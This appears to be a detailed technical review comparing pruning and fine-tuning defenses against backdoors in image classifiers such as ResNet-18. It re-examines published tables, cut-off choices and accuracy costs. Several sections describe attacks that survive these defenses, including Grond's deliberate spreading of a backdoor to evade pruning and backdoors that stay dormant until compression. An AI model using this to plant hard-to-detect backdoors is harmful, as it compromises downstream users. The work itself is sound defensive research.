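A stronger detector can also hide a weaker one. With scores of 10 and 2.5 among fourteen channels at 1.0, CLP flags the first but misses the second, which is only 0.39 standard deviations above the mean. If the defender removed the stronger detector and recomputed the cut-off for the other fifteen channels, the weaker one would be 3.74 standard deviations above the mean and CLP would flag it. Repeating the rule doesn't help with two equal detectors, because the first pass removes nothing.

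ResNet-18's layers are wider, so CLP can flag more equal detectors in each one. In a 64-channel layer of this simple kind, CLP flags up to six equal detectors but misses all of them if there are seven. In a 512-channel layer, the limit is 51. Variation among the ordinary channels raises the standard deviation and can lower these limits, so CLP may miss a backdoor spread over many channels even when their number is well below the limits given here.

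It is unclear how close CLP comes to the ceiling in practice. Zheng and colleagues don't report how many channels it pruned from any of their models, and no later paper appears to have published a count. Anyone with the models could get the count in a few seconds, and could do the same for an otherwise identical model trained without poisoned data.

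## Checking that the backdoor is gone and what the pruning cost

A defender who has set aside some clean images can measure how much clean accuracy the model lost in pruning. If she doesn't have the trigger, she has to rely on researchers' tests with planted backdoors to judge whether the pruning worked. The results of those tests vary a lot with the set-up, particularly with how the researchers choose the pruning cut-off.

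### ANP with 5,000, 500 and 50 clean images

Wu and Wang tested ANP against six attacks, using ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10. They ran each defense five times with different random seeds and kept ANP's mask cut-off at 0.2 throughout. Before pruning, the six models had an average clean accuracy of 93.99% and an average attack success rate of 97.59%. The table shows the attack success rate after pruning and the percentage-point loss in clean accuracy.

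| Attack | Attack success, 5,000 images | 500 images | 50 images | Accuracy lost, 5,000 images | 500 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3.34% | 0.45% | 0.45% | 0.72 | 3.53 | 7.11 |
| Blended | 2.13% | 0.46% | 5.70% | 0.96 | 1.38 | 6.70 |
| Input-aware, all-to-one | 1.32% | 0.88% | 1.84% | 0.49 | 1.27 | 5.35 |
| Input-aware, all-to-all | 0.79% | 0.86% | 1.43% | 0.54 | 1.31 | 8.44 |
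| Clean-label | 3.65% | 3.98% | 0.23% | 0.41 | 1.11 | 7.05 |
| SIG | 0.28% | 0.28% | 2.85% | −0.01 | 0.24 | 4.10 |
| Average | 1.92% | 1.15% | 2.08% | 0.52 | 1.47 | 6.46 |

With a hundredth as many clean images, ANP removed the backdoors about as well but reduced accuracy by twelve times as much.

Wu and Wang write that ANP always brings the attack success rate below 5%, even with 50 images. But the rate for the Blended attack averages 5.70%, with a standard deviation of 8.87 points over the five runs. One run at about 22% and four near 2% would give roughly these values, so an unlucky defender with 50 images could be left with a partly working backdoor.

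The BadNets figures for 500 and 50 images are identical, including their standard deviation of 0.17 points. Two separate sets of five runs would rarely agree that closely, so one of the entries may be a copying error.

The next table compares ANP with two other defenses that Wu and Wang ran on the same models. Each cell gives the average attack success rate after the defense and the average accuracy lost, calculated from their individual results. The fine-tuning results use the higher of their two learning rates, 0.02.

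| Defense | 5,000 images | 500 images | 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.7%, 8.7 points | 3.0%, 7.0 points | 24.2%, 14.5 points |
| Fine-Pruning | 2.2%, 7.2 points | 21.3%, 2.0 points | 34.2%, 3.6 points |
| ANP | 1.9%, 0.5 points | 1.2%, 1.5 points | 2.1%, 6.5 points |

With 5,000 images, all three defenses removed the backdoors, and ANP's only advantage was that it kept more accuracy. With 50 images, Fine-Pruning kept more accuracy than ANP, but a third of the triggered images still received the attacker's chosen label.

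The comparison at 5,000 images probably favours ANP. Fine-tuning and Fine-Pruning both lost more accuracy with 5,000 images than with 500, although more data should normally help. Wu and Wang suspect that a network easily overfits 500 images and so stays closer to its original state. All three methods ran for 2,000 steps regardless of the amount of data, and someone with 5,000 images would probably have chosen different settings for fine-tuning.

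### CLP without any images

Zheng and colleagues trained ResNet-18 models on about 95% of the training images, with a poisoning rate of 10%. They tested seven attacks on CIFAR-10 and seven on Tiny ImageNet, which contains small photographs in 200 classes. They report one result per attack, with no measure of variation across repeated runs.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, attack success before and after | Accuracy lost | Tiny ImageNet, attack success before and after | Accuracy lost |
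|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, all-to-one | 100.00% → 1.38% | 0.40 | 99.89% → 0.61% | 0.05 |
| BadNets, all-to-all | 93.89% → 1.06% | 0.91 | not tested | |
| Trojan | 100.00% → 2.06% | 0.52 | 99.99% → 0.77% | 0.23 |
| Clean-label | 100.00% → 2.84% | 1.25 | 84.74% → 0.41% | 0.23 |
| Blended | 99.62% → 1.90% | 0.10 | 99.70% → 0.74% | 0.18 |
| Input-aware | 97.91% → 9.88% | 1.09 | 98.28% → 8.70% | 2.31 |
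| WaNet | 99.67% → 0.56% | 0.44 | 99.92% → 1.57% | 1.24 |
| SSBA | not tested | | 99.78% → 0.42% | 3.02 |
| Average | 98.72% → 2.81% | 0.67 | 97.47% → 1.89% | 1.04 |

These are strong results for a method that uses no images, and they cover fairly different kinds of trigger.

Zheng and colleagues reran ANP on the same models, with 500 clean images on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on Tiny ImageNet. ANP left an average attack success rate of 18.23% on CIFAR-10 and 17.62% on Tiny ImageNet, and lowered accuracy by 1.49 and 2.52 points. Most of each average comes from one attack, all-to-all BadNets on CIFAR-10 (86.22%) and WaNet on Tiny ImageNet (86.98%). Without these two attacks, the averages are 6.9% and 6.1% for ANP, against 3.1% and 1.9% for CLP. CLP still does better, but by a much smaller margin than in the printed averages.

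Zheng and colleagues may have tested a weaker version of ANP. Wu and Wang needed about eleven times as long to run it on the same network with the same number of images. Faster hardware may account for some of the difference, but Zheng and colleagues don't give the number of rounds, and using far fewer than 2,000 would have weakened the method.

### Misprints in the CLP tables

The preprint and the version that Zheng and colleagues published at the European Conference on Computer Vision contain the same figures, including several that can't all be right.

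On CIFAR-10, ANP and Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) have identical results for three of the seven attacks. NAD works quite differently, fine-tuning a copy of the model on clean images and then training the original to match the copy's internal attention maps.

| Attack | Clean accuracy printed for both | Attack success printed for both |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets, all-to-one | 91.67% | 5.40% |
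| Input-aware | 93.52% | 10.61% |
| WaNet | 94.12% | 0.51% |

ANP and NAD are unrelated methods and are unlikely to agree to the second decimal in six numbers, so one column is probably wrong. ANP's average attack success rate matches its seven rows, whereas NAD's rows average 3.67% and the table gives 4.30%. This suggests that ANP's figures replaced NAD's, but the evidence is mixed because NAD's average accuracy does match its rows. Until someone repeats the tests, it is safer to compare ANP and CLP on the four unaffected attacks.

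The Tiny ImageNet table also has errors in NAD's summary. NAD's rows average 45.57%, but the table gives the average as 62.13% and prints 45.57 one line lower, where the fall in attack success should be. CLP's averages match its rows on both datasets to within rounding.

A third problem is that the labels "1%" and "10%" appear to be swapped in the test of different poisoning rates. Most of the figures labelled 1% repeat the main results, which Zheng and colleagues obtained at 10%. They write that the clean-label attack kept a success rate of about 10% at the 1% poisoning rate, but their table has this result in the row for 10%. The table also shows Blended succeeding on 100% of triggered images in the unpruned model at the 1% rate and on 83.63% at the 10% rate, although more poisoned images should make the attack stronger. The table below shows the attack success rates after CLP with the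 labels exchanged.

| Poisoning rate, corrected | BadNets, all-to-one | BadNets, all-to-all | Trojan | Clean-label | Blended | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.38% | 1.06% | 0.92% | 2.84% | 1.90% | 1.62% |
| 5% | 6.42% | 0.76% | 5.56% | 5.96% | 2.34% | 4.21% |
| 1% | 2.76% | 0.74% | 3.32% | 10.04% | 0.83% | 3.54% |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the poisoning rate makes little difference, and the corrected order doesn't much change that conclusion. In that order, the results show no advantage for CLP at low poisoning rates, although batch normalization could, as suggested earlier, make a detector easier to find when its trigger is rarer. Training on fewer poisoned images may well produce a detector with smaller weights, which would cancel the effect.

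### One attack, four results for ANP

A third group, Xu and colleagues, ran ANP on two sets of models in the 2026 audit *TARE*. They trained the first set with BackdoorBench, a public library of attacks and defenses whose leaderboard many papers cite, and the second with their own code. The table compares four tests of ANP against the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10.

| Test | Clean images | How the researchers chose the cut-off | Attack success after ANP | Accuracy lost |
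|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Wang | 500 | Mask below 0.2 | 0.45% | 3.5 points |
| Zheng and colleagues | 500 | Adjusted for best performance | 5.40% (a figure also printed for NAD) | 2.2 points |
| Xu and colleagues, BackdoorBench | 2,500 | Lowest attack success on the test set, within an accuracy limit | At most 5% in all 11 models | 6.5 points |
| Xu and colleagues, own code | 2,500 | As much pruning as a loss of two points allows | 51% on average over 14 models | 2.0 points |

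Small differences between the rows of the table mean little, because the tests differ in more than the clean images and the cut-off. The poisoning rate was 5% in Wu and Wang's models and in the models from Xu and colleagues' own code, and 10% in the other two tests. Training lasted 200, 150, 100 and 40 passes over the data, in the order of the table. BackdoorBench also uses PreAct-ResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18 that places the normalization and the ReLU before each convolution.

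The last row differs too much from the others to dismiss this way. ANP brought the attack success rate to 5% or less in only three of those 14 models, and left it at 96.5% in the worst case. The attack was the simplest one in the literature, and the defender had five times as many images as in Wu and Wang's main test.

Xu and colleagues also trained BadNets models in their own code with BackdoorBench's number of passes and learning rate. With the two-point limit, ANP pruned nothing in these models and left the attack success rate at 90%. That should happen only if every cut-off tested lowered clean accuracy by more than two points. So the training recipe by itself doesn't explain why ANP removed the backdoor from all 11 BackdoorBench models. The rule for choosing the cut-off is a more likely reason, though the two code bases also differ in other ways.

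An earlier implementation of ANP used a different mask and cut-off rule, and it reduced accuracy by 8.3 points. Correcting both brought the loss down to 2.0 points. Published figures for "ANP" may therefore come from rather different procedures.

### Choosing the cut-off with the trigger in hand

BackdoorBench's version of ANP tries a series of cut-offs and measures clean accuracy and attack success on the test set at each. It rejects any cut-off that lowers clean accuracy by more than 10% of its original value, about nine points for these models, and keeps the remaining one with the lowest attack success rate. Xu and colleagues call this procedure an oracle because it relies on information that only the attacker or the researcher has.

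The RNP cut-offs tabulated earlier show how much it can help to know the attack success rate. A defender who limited the accuracy loss to one point would have stopped at 0.65, with most of the backdoor still working, while a two-point limit would have let her go on to 0.7 and remove it. She could not have told from clean accuracy which cut-off removed the backdoor, but a researcher who can see the attack success rate would choose 0.7.

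The oracle also has an advantage when attack success rises again with further pruning, as it did with Wu and Wang's masks from 20 rounds. It would stop where attack success is lowest, but a defender who prunes as much as her accuracy limit allows could prune past that point.

The advantage of picking the best of many measurements comes almost entirely from knowing where the backdoor fails. Luck adds little here. CIFAR-10 has 9,000 test images outside the target class, so a measured attack success rate of 1% has a standard error of only about 0.1 percentage points.

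By this standard, CLP's original test was stricter than its rivals' tests. Zheng and colleagues used one value of u for all seven attacks on each dataset, but tuned ANP's cut-off, Fine-Pruning's pruning ratio and a setting of NAD for best performance. They don't say whether they used attack success to choose those settings. CLP also had some help, because they plotted attack success against u and used a different value for each of the two datasets.

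Using the same cut-off for every model, such as Wu and Wang's mask value of 0.2, avoids the oracle. Xu and colleagues tried a fixed rule on eight of their own models by pruning 20% of the channels. ANP then removed the backdoor from five models, with a loss of 7.67 points, but ruined two others.

This second rule differs from the fixed threshold in Wu and Wang's paper, although they equate the two at one point. In the Blended experiment, Wu and Wang's threshold removed about a quarter as many channels as a 20% prune would. The second rule's poor result is a reason to be wary of pruning a large fixed fraction, but it doesn't test the threshold that Wu and Wang recommend.

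### Low attack success in a ruined model

A low attack success rate is only useful if the model still works. A network that labels every picture "cat" never outputs "plane", so an attack aimed at "plane" has a success rate of zero. This problem occurs in practice in automated tests. An early version of Xu and colleagues' ANP code reduced some models to 10% clean accuracy, which is no better than guessing among ten classes, and their success criterion still counted the backdoors as removed.

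They now also require clean accuracy to stay within 20 points of its original value. In their larger set of tests, this excluded 48 RNP runs in which the attack success rate was below 5% only because the method had destroyed the model.

BackdoorBench combines both measurements in one score, the defense effectiveness rating:

DER = ½ · [max(0, ΔA) − max(0, ΔQ) + 1],

where ΔA is the fall in attack success and ΔQ the fall in clean accuracy, both as fractions. A defense that changes nothing scores 0.5. CLP's averages on CIFAR-10 give ½ · (0.959 − 0.007 + 1) = 0.976. A defense that ruins the model, taking attack success from 100% to 0% and accuracy from 94% to 10%, scores ½ · (1 − 0.84 + 1) = 0.58. The rating thus puts a useless classifier above an untouched one, which may be defensible for a model with a backdoor but would be a bad recommendation for a model without one.

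The attack success rate also needs checking before pruning. Xu and colleagues trained eleven WaNet models with BackdoorBench, and three of them had normal clean accuracy but attack success rates of only 37%, 64% and 75% before any defense. If a researcher trains one model per attack and doesn't report this initial rate, a defense can get credit for removing a backdoor that the model never fully learned.

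### What ANP costs a never-poisoned twin

None of these tests measures the effect of pruning a model that has no backdoor. ANP learns the masks and prunes without first checking whether a backdoor is present, so a clean model can lose accuracy too.

To measure this loss of accuracy, Xu and colleagues trained a never-poisoned twin of each backdoored model, using the same recipe, schedule and random seed, and ran the same defense on both. They call the twin's loss of accuracy the *tare*, after the weight of a container, which is subtracted when weighing its contents. They note that in 2025 Abad, Krček and colleagues had already run defenses on unattacked models and recommended doing so.

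The twins in the BackdoorBench tests weren't entirely clean, because the software doesn't accept a poisoning rate of zero. Most were trained on 50,000 images, ten of them poisoned, and Xu and colleagues accepted a twin only if its attack success rate stayed below 5%. When they bypassed the software's restriction and trained twins with no poisoned images, the measured damage from pruning changed by at most 0.35 points. With the Blended attack, ten poisoned images gave an attack success rate of 11–16%, compared with 2–3% in models trained without the trigger, so the twins for that attack were trained with a single poisoned image.

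The table shows the average accuracy lost over eleven BadNets models and their twins. The backdoored models' losses are the sum of two columns that Xu and colleagues report. Every defense except Neural Cleanse brought attack success to 5% or less in all eleven models. Neural Cleanse did so in eight, and its row averages only those eight.

| Defense | Lost by the backdoored models | Lost by the twins |
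|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 points | 0.13 points |
| NAD | 2.10 points | 0.33 points |
| Fine-Pruning | −0.22 points (a gain) | 1.05 points |
| Neural Cleanse | 1.53 points | 1.31 points |
| ANP | 6.50 points | 2.49 points |

ANP reduces the twins' performance more than any other defense in the table. The twins have no working backdoor to remove, so all of that loss comes from pruning channels that serve the ordinary task. Neural Cleanse repairs a model only if its detector finds a backdoor, which should have spared the twins, but the detector gave false positives on five of the eleven.

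Xu and colleagues advise against subtracting 2.49 from 6.50 and attributing the remaining four points to the backdoor's removal. The backdoored models started 2.06 points below their twins, and a lower starting point can change how much accuracy a model loses under a defense even when there is no backdoor. For ANP specifically, the oracle also complicates the comparison because it picks the cut-off with the lowest attack success rate. It can therefore prune a backdoored model more heavily than a twin, where that rate is low from the start.

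Xu and colleagues then chose the cut-off for the same learned masks again, using a rule that does not use attack success. The twins' average loss rose from 2.49 to 6.44 points, and the average for the WaNet twins rose from 1.78 to 6.79. Before the comparison, they had predicted that the two rules would agree to within a point, and they report that this prediction was wrong.

This is probably because a harmless model doesn't need heavy pruning under the oracle. A rule without access to the trigger can't distinguish a harmless model from a backdoored one, so it has to prune both as if a backdoor might remain. The figure of 6.44 is therefore closer to the accuracy loss a real defender would see. A stricter accuracy limit would reduce that loss but could leave the backdoor in place.

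For a defender, the cost to harmless models can matter more than the cost to backdoored ones. If p is the probability that a downloaded model has a backdoor, her expected loss is

(1 − p) · (loss of the twin) + p · (loss of the backdoored model).

With p = 10%, the average loss from ANP under the oracle is 0.9 × 2.49 + 0.1 × 6.50 = 2.9 points, and more than three quarters of this comes from harmless models. Under the rule without the trigger, harmless models alone contribute 0.9 × 6.44 = 5.8 points.

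The losses behind these averages vary widely between models. The 95% interval for the twins' mean loss of 2.49 points runs from 0.39 to 4.60, which implies a standard deviation of about three points across twins. Wu and Wang's standard deviation for BadNets with 500 images was only 0.41 points. They report no spread for the models before pruning, so their five runs probably repeated the defense on one backdoored model, while Xu and colleagues retrained everything each time. Another model's accuracy loss under ANP may differ from a single published figure by several points.

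Under the oracle, the twins' average loss also varied by attack, from 1.43 to 4.72 points across seven attacks. The groups of twins with the lowest and highest averages were among five that had the same training schedule and nearly the same initial accuracy, between 93.7% and 93.9%. Each group had only five to eleven twins, so much of the range may be chance.

CLP would be easier to test on unpoisoned models, because its scores involve no random search. Zheng and colleagues didn't run that test, so their average accuracy losses of 0.67 and 1.04 points may partly reflect pruning that would lower an unpoisoned model's accuracy too.

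### When a defense appears to improve the model

On some backdoored models, fine-tuning appears to raise clean accuracy, which makes pruning's effect on accuracy look worse by comparison. Xu and colleagues traced many of these gains to a setting in BackdoorBench. Training normally ends with a lower learning rate so that the weights can settle. For WaNet, BppAttack and the input-aware attack, the benchmark schedules the first reduction at epoch 100 but stops training at that point, so the reduction never takes effect. The attacks' original code uses the same schedule but trains for 600 to 1,000 epochs.

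The resulting models are not fully trained, so a defense that continues training can raise their accuracy. Fine-tuning raised accuracy by 1.99 points on the WaNet twins, which have no backdoor to remove. When Xu and colleagues repeated the test with only the learning-rate schedule changed, the accuracy of the untreated twins rose from 91.50% to 94.18%. The average effect of fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning and NAD on the twins' accuracy went from a gain of 1.84 points to a loss of 0.78.

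ANP and CLP don't train the remaining weights, so they can't make up for unfinished training. ANP lost accuracy on the WaNet twins under the original schedule. For these three attacks, fine-tuning methods therefore have an advantage unrelated to backdoors of about two points over pure pruning in the leaderboard's accuracy column.

Fine-tuning has an advantage in accuracy but isn't better at removing backdoors. In 69 tests on four other attacks in the benchmark, including Blended, the three defenses (fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning and NAD) reduced attack success to 5% or less only once.

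## Which attacks the signal misses

A few near-total failures don't show in the average results. After Zheng and colleagues ran ANP on their own models, the all-to-all BadNets attack still succeeded on 86.22% of triggered CIFAR-10 images, and WaNet on 86.98% of triggered Tiny ImageNet images.

The raw attack success rate overstates how well ANP worked against the all-to-all BadNets attack. Clean accuracy limits the success of an all-to-all attack, and ANP lowered clean accuracy from 94.60% to 90.29%. Relative to that limit, the attack kept about 95% of its strength.

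The choice of target labels alone can't explain the failure, because Wu and Wang used ANP to cut the success rate of the all-to-all version of the input-aware attack to 0.86%. That choice may still contribute if all-to-all backdoors depend on ordinary channels, which ANP tries to keep.

The WaNet model also resisted other defenses. The attack success rate was still 97.45% after fine-tuning, 87.79% after NAD and 23.70% after Fine-Pruning, but CLP reduced it to 1.57%. ANP's perturbation budget may also have been unsuitable. Zheng and colleagues mention adjusting ANP's cut-off but not its budget, and a later group used a budget of 0.2 instead of 0.4 on this dataset.

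CLP did not fail that badly in the same tests. Its weakest results were against the input-aware attack, which still succeeded 9.88% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 8.70% on Tiny ImageNet. The clean-label attack allowed the least error in choosing the cut-off, and it still succeeded about 10% of the time at the lowest poisoning rate.

### Which weaknesses recur

A single result may reflect one unusual model, so the table compares the same attacks across research groups, using attack success rates on CIFAR-10 after pruning. It includes figures from *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and leaves out three ANP results that Zheng and colleagues also printed for NAD.

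| Attack | ANP, Wu and Wang | ANP, Zheng and colleagues | ANP, RNP paper | ANP, Xu, Liu and colleagues | CLP, Zheng and colleagues | CLP, Xu, Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, all-to-one | 0.45% | omitted | 0.53% | 1.06% | 1.38% | 49.02% |
| Blended | 0.46% | 5.03% | 0.50% | 0.33% | 1.90% | 0.54% |
| Input-aware | 0.88% | omitted | 9.20% | 0.71% | 9.88% | 0.74% |
| WaNet | not tested | omitted | 13.14% | 0.49% | 0.56% | 2.12% |
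| Clean-label | 3.98% | 11.76% | 15.20% | 24.43% | 2.84% | 0.38% |

The clean-label attack has the highest remaining success rate in all four ANP columns. This is the most consistent weakness of either method, but none of the groups measured its cause. Leaving the labels unchanged can't be enough to defeat ANP, because SIG also leaves them unchanged, and ANP reduced SIG's success rate to 0.28% in Wu and Wang's tests and 1.19% in the RNP paper's.

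The two groups found CLP to be weak against different attacks. In Xu, Liu and colleagues' tests, CLP removed the input-aware and clean-label backdoors but only about half of the BadNets attack, and clean accuracy fell by 4.1 points. They poisoned 5% of the training images, compared with Zheng and colleagues' 10%. The poisoning rate can't explain much of the difference, because CLP reduced BadNets' success rate to 6.42% when Zheng and colleagues tested it at 5%. Xu, Liu and colleagues also used a learning rate ten times lower, which may have affected how the backdoor was spread across channels, but they didn't test this.

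### Twelve known attacks

Xu, Liu and colleagues tested twelve known attacks on ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10. They ran ANP and CLP with the default settings from each method's public code, without tuning either to individual attacks. They gave ANP 1% of the training data and CLP none.

Several of the attacks are newer than those in the earlier tests. AdvDoor and Narcissus use triggers that resemble features of the target class, and Narcissus also leaves the labels unchanged. Adap-blend is a variant of Blended meant to make the network's internal features similar for triggered and clean images. SSDT works only on images from chosen classes and varies its trigger. DFST keeps the network from learning simple trigger features.

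Xu, Liu and colleagues also ran CLP on ResNet-18, again, with the German traffic sign dataset, and on InceptionNeXt-Small, a more recent convolutional network, with a 200-class subset of ImageNet. The table gives the attack success rate after pruning.

| Attack | ANP, CIFAR-10 | CLP, CIFAR-10 | CLP, traffic signs | CLP, ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.06% | 49.02% | 0.47% | 64.86% |
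| Blended | 0.33% | 0.54% | 0.00% | 23.38% |
| WaNet | 0.49% | 2.12% | 18.14% | 99.78% |
| Input-aware | 0.71% | 0.74% | 14.63% | 84.49% |
| AdvDoor | 28.83% | 6.13% | 66.39% | 100% |
| BppAttack | 2.97% | 1.89% | 2.29% | 2.34% |
| Clean-label | 24.43% | 0.38% | not tested | not tested |
| Narcissus | 49.18% | 97.82% | 97.60% | 86.37% |
| Adap-blend | 67.73% | 99.62% | not tested | not tested |
| SSDT | 0.60% | 1.20% | 19.31% | 94.00% |
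| DFST | 3.72% | 3.53% | not tested | not tested |
| DFBA | 9.55% | 9.57% | not tested | not tested |

Xu, Liu and colleagues count an attack as surviving if it still succeeds at least 60% of the time. By that standard, only Adap-blend survives ANP on CIFAR-10, and Narcissus and Adap-blend survive CLP. But an attack that works a quarter of the time is still dangerous, and with a 10% threshold, AdvDoor, Narcissus and the clean-label attack also survive ANP, and BadNets also survives CLP.

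Narcissus and Adap-blend survive both ANP and CLP. CLP removes most of the AdvDoor and clean-label backdoors that ANP leaves in place, and ANP removes the BadNets backdoor that CLP does not. A defender with clean images might therefore gain something from using both, although none of these tests combined them.

Pruning with CLP left almost all of the attack in place in the Narcissus and Adap-blend models, while clean accuracy fell by only 0.4 and 0.3 points, respectively. A defender without the trigger might mistake such a small loss for a good sign.

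More attacks survive CLP on the larger datasets. Five of the eight tested on traffic signs still succeed more than 10% of the time, as do seven of the eight on ImageNet. BppAttack is the only one that CLP brings below 10% on all three datasets. The ImageNet results are hard to interpret because the network changed along with the images, and Zheng and colleagues had already found that the best value of u differs between architectures. On the BadNets model, CLP pruned channels that the network needed, lowering clean accuracy from 80.65% to 70.74%, but the attack succeeded 64.86% of the time.

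The signal could miss these attacks because no backdoor channel stands out in its layer, because the network also needs the backdoor channels to classify clean images, or because the backdoor isn't active in the weights the defender examines.

### When no channel stands out

Xu, Liu and colleagues measured the trigger-activated change to find out which channels respond to a known trigger. Zheng and colleagues had compared this quantity with the Lipschitz bound but had not reported a comparison with benign models. In a layer with 512 channels, Xu, Liu and colleagues found much higher values in backdoored models than in benign ones. This difference shows that the large responses come from the backdoor, but not whether the Lipschitz bounds also differ.

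They then pruned the channels with the largest trigger-activated changes. For each of ten known attacks, they found a cut-off that removed the backdoor and kept clean accuracy high. They chose these cut-offs using the attack success rate, so a defender couldn't repeat the procedure.

The pruning test still helps explain why ANP and CLP fail. Five of the twelve attacks stayed above 10% after at least one of the two methods on CIFAR-10, and the pruning test covered all but two of the twelve. Therefore, in at least three of the five, someone who knew the trigger could remove the backdoor channels with little harm to the network. Those channels stood out in their response to the trigger, but ANP or CLP did not rank them highly enough.

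Xu, Liu and colleagues also used a learned mask, as the detector BAN does, to split the features entering the final classification layer into benign and backdoor parts. The backdoor part was prominent for WaNet, the input-aware attack and BppAttack. ANP and CLP each cut the success rates of all three to below 3% on CIFAR-10. The backdoor part was less prominent for AdvDoor, Narcissus and Adap-blend, which include the two attacks that survived both methods. This fits the idea that less prominent backdoors are harder to prune, but it is a correlation and describes only the last layer.

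Xu, Liu and colleagues suggest that a trigger that barely changes the image needs a stronger response inside the network. The definition of the Lipschitz constant supports part of this. If a channel's output must change by c to flip the prediction, and the trigger changes the image by a Euclidean length t, then

Lipschitz constant of the channel ≥ c / t.

With c = 4, a trigger of length 2 requires a constant of at least 2, and a trigger of length 0.5 requires at least 8.

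This doesn't guarantee that CLP will find the channel. The required sensitivity may come from earlier layers, which contribute equally to every channel in the layer being examined and so don't affect the ranking. The required change may also be spread over several channels, and CLP can't flag them all if there are more than its limit on flagged channels.

A trigger that is hard to see can also be long in the Euclidean sense. Narcissus may change each of the image's 3,072 colour values by up to 16 steps out of 255. Its length can therefore reach

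√3072 × 16/255 ≈ 3.5.

A 3×3 patch changes only 27 values, so its L2 norm can't exceed √27, or about 5.2, and is usually well below that. The faint pattern can have about the same L2 norm as the visible patch, so its channels don't need to be more sensitive.

ANP detects channels that cause errors when perturbed, so it would miss a dormant channel with a wide enough margin. Nobody has checked whether such channels explain any of the attacks that survived. Zheng and colleagues suggest that CLP has a narrow margin on the clean-label attack because the attack's channels have smaller bounds, but this is also a conjecture. It doesn't apply to the model that Xu, Liu and colleagues trained, where CLP's default cut-off reduced the attack's success rate to 0.38%.

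### When clean images need the same channels

In their study of kernel length, Li and colleagues found that some channels serve both the clean task and the backdoor. It is less clear whether these channels are why particular attacks survive.

Adap-blend may be one attack that the signal misses. Pruning with ANP lowered clean accuracy by 6.3 points and still left the attack success rate at 67.73%. Pruning with RNP reduced the success rate to 1.56%, but clean accuracy fell by 14.1 points. FST, a fine-tuning method that pushes the network's features away from their original values, reduced the success rate to 1.19% with a 1.8-point loss in clean accuracy. Fine-tuning can change what a channel does when clean and backdoored inputs share it, while pruning can only remove the channel.

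However, Xu, Liu and colleagues conclude from their pruning test with the known trigger that backdoor channels can be separated from benign ones in all known attacks. If that is true of Adap-blend, then ANP and RNP lost accuracy because they pruned the wrong channels, and a better ranking would have avoided most of the loss. The accuracy figures alone aren't enough to tell which of these explanations is right.

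Feature collision is a clearer counterexample. It survived ANP in the RNP paper's tests, but RNP removed nearly all of the backdoor while lowering accuracy by only about two points, so shared channels can't have made that backdoor impossible to prune.

The triggers of Narcissus and AdvDoor resemble features of the target class, so they may activate channels that the network also uses to recognize genuine members of that class. This would explain why these attacks are hard to prune, but Xu, Liu and colleagues didn't test this explanation by removing those channels one at a time.

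Such a trigger might also mislead a model that was never poisoned, as an ordinary adversarial example does. Pruning can't remove a weakness that the model would have without the backdoor, so part of the remaining attack success may not come from the backdoor. The attack success rate on an otherwise identical model that was never poisoned would show how large that part is, but Xu, Liu and colleagues don't report this rate for these triggers.

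### When the backdoor is inactive as delivered

Some backdoors work only after the user has compressed the model. Yang, Xu and colleagues call these conditional backdoors in *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*. Some become active when the user prunes the network to make it smaller, and others when the user quantizes it, rounding its weights so that they take fewer bits to store.

In one pruning example, the delivered model had a clean accuracy of 90.93% and an attack success rate of only 0.40%, so even a tester who had the trigger would have found nothing wrong. After standard compression pruned half the network, clean accuracy fell to 81.74% and the attack success rate rose to 99.99%.

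Yang and colleagues applied each defense to the original model, then compressed the model and measured how well the attack worked. They tested two quantization backdoors, one of which the attacker trains using a clean model's predictions. EFRAP is a defense designed for quantization backdoors. Yang and colleagues' own method, LMR, estimates the target label, trains the network to keep clean images of other classes well away from that label, and then prunes the most affected inputs of the final layer.

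| Defense | Quantization | Quantization, with a clean model's help | Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.73% | 99.58% | 99.99% |
| Fine-Pruning | 84.00% | 8.52% | 83.01% |
| NAD | 1.12% | 19.70% | 27.34% |
| RNP | 0.54% | 80.49% | 7.56% |
| MNP | 0.70% | 1.01% | 4.71% |
| EFRAP | 0.60% | 0.61% | 99.38% |
| LMR | 0.47% | 0.14% | 1.54% |

They didn't test ANP or CLP, so the claim that these methods would miss conditional backdoors is only an inference. ANP looks for channels that cause errors when it rescales them. Rounding changes each weight separately, and by much less. If 8-bit quantization divides a weight range symmetric about zero into 255 equal steps, rounding moves a weight by at most 1/255 of the largest absolute weight, or about 0.4%. ANP's budget allows changes a hundred times as large, but ANP scales all of a channel's weights by the same factor, so it may be unable to reproduce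 the pattern of small changes that activates the backdoor.

The results for MNP cast some doubt on that inference. Yang and colleagues list MNP among the defenses that don't cover conditional backdoors, but in their own test it reduced all three to below 5%. MNP uses kernel length, which is related to CLP's score, so an inactive backdoor can evidently leave traces that a weight-based method can use. However, MNP finds these traces only after training the network to perform worse on clean images, a step CLP lacks. MNP also lowered accuracy by 5.4 and 6.3 points on the two quantized models.

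ANP and CLP are unlikely to activate a pruning backdoor themselves. Yang and colleagues' example activates when the user prunes between 30% and 90% of the network. With Wu and Wang's default settings, ANP removed about 5% of the channels from their Blended model, and CLP can't remove as much as 10% at its usual cut-off. The risk comes from compressing the network afterwards, which can activate the backdoor, so a defender who plans to compress a model would benefit from testing the compressed version too.

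### Deliberate evasion and the defenders' reply

Xu, Liu and colleagues show that an attacker who controls training can keep the backdoor from concentrating in conspicuous channels. Their attack, Grond, still succeeded on 94.01% of triggered CIFAR-10 images after pruning with ANP and 87.89% after pruning with CLP.

They also tried two defenses designed specifically against Grond. The first pruned the channels that responded most to Grond's trigger, which requires far more information than a defender would have in practice. This had worked against ten known attacks, but with Grond it lowered clean accuracy, because the backdoor channels were hard to separate from the benign ones. This harm to the clean task was measured directly, unlike in the case of Adap-blend.

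The second defense added noise to the weights and biases of the batch normalization layers, within a range similar to Wu and Wang's budget. The table compares Grond with a benign model.

| Noise range | Clean accuracy, benign model | Clean accuracy, Grond | Attack success, Grond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.76% | 94.16% | 98.04% |
| 0.2 | 93.82% | 93.18% | 96.22% |
| 0.4 | 85.65% | 88.33% | 99.42% |
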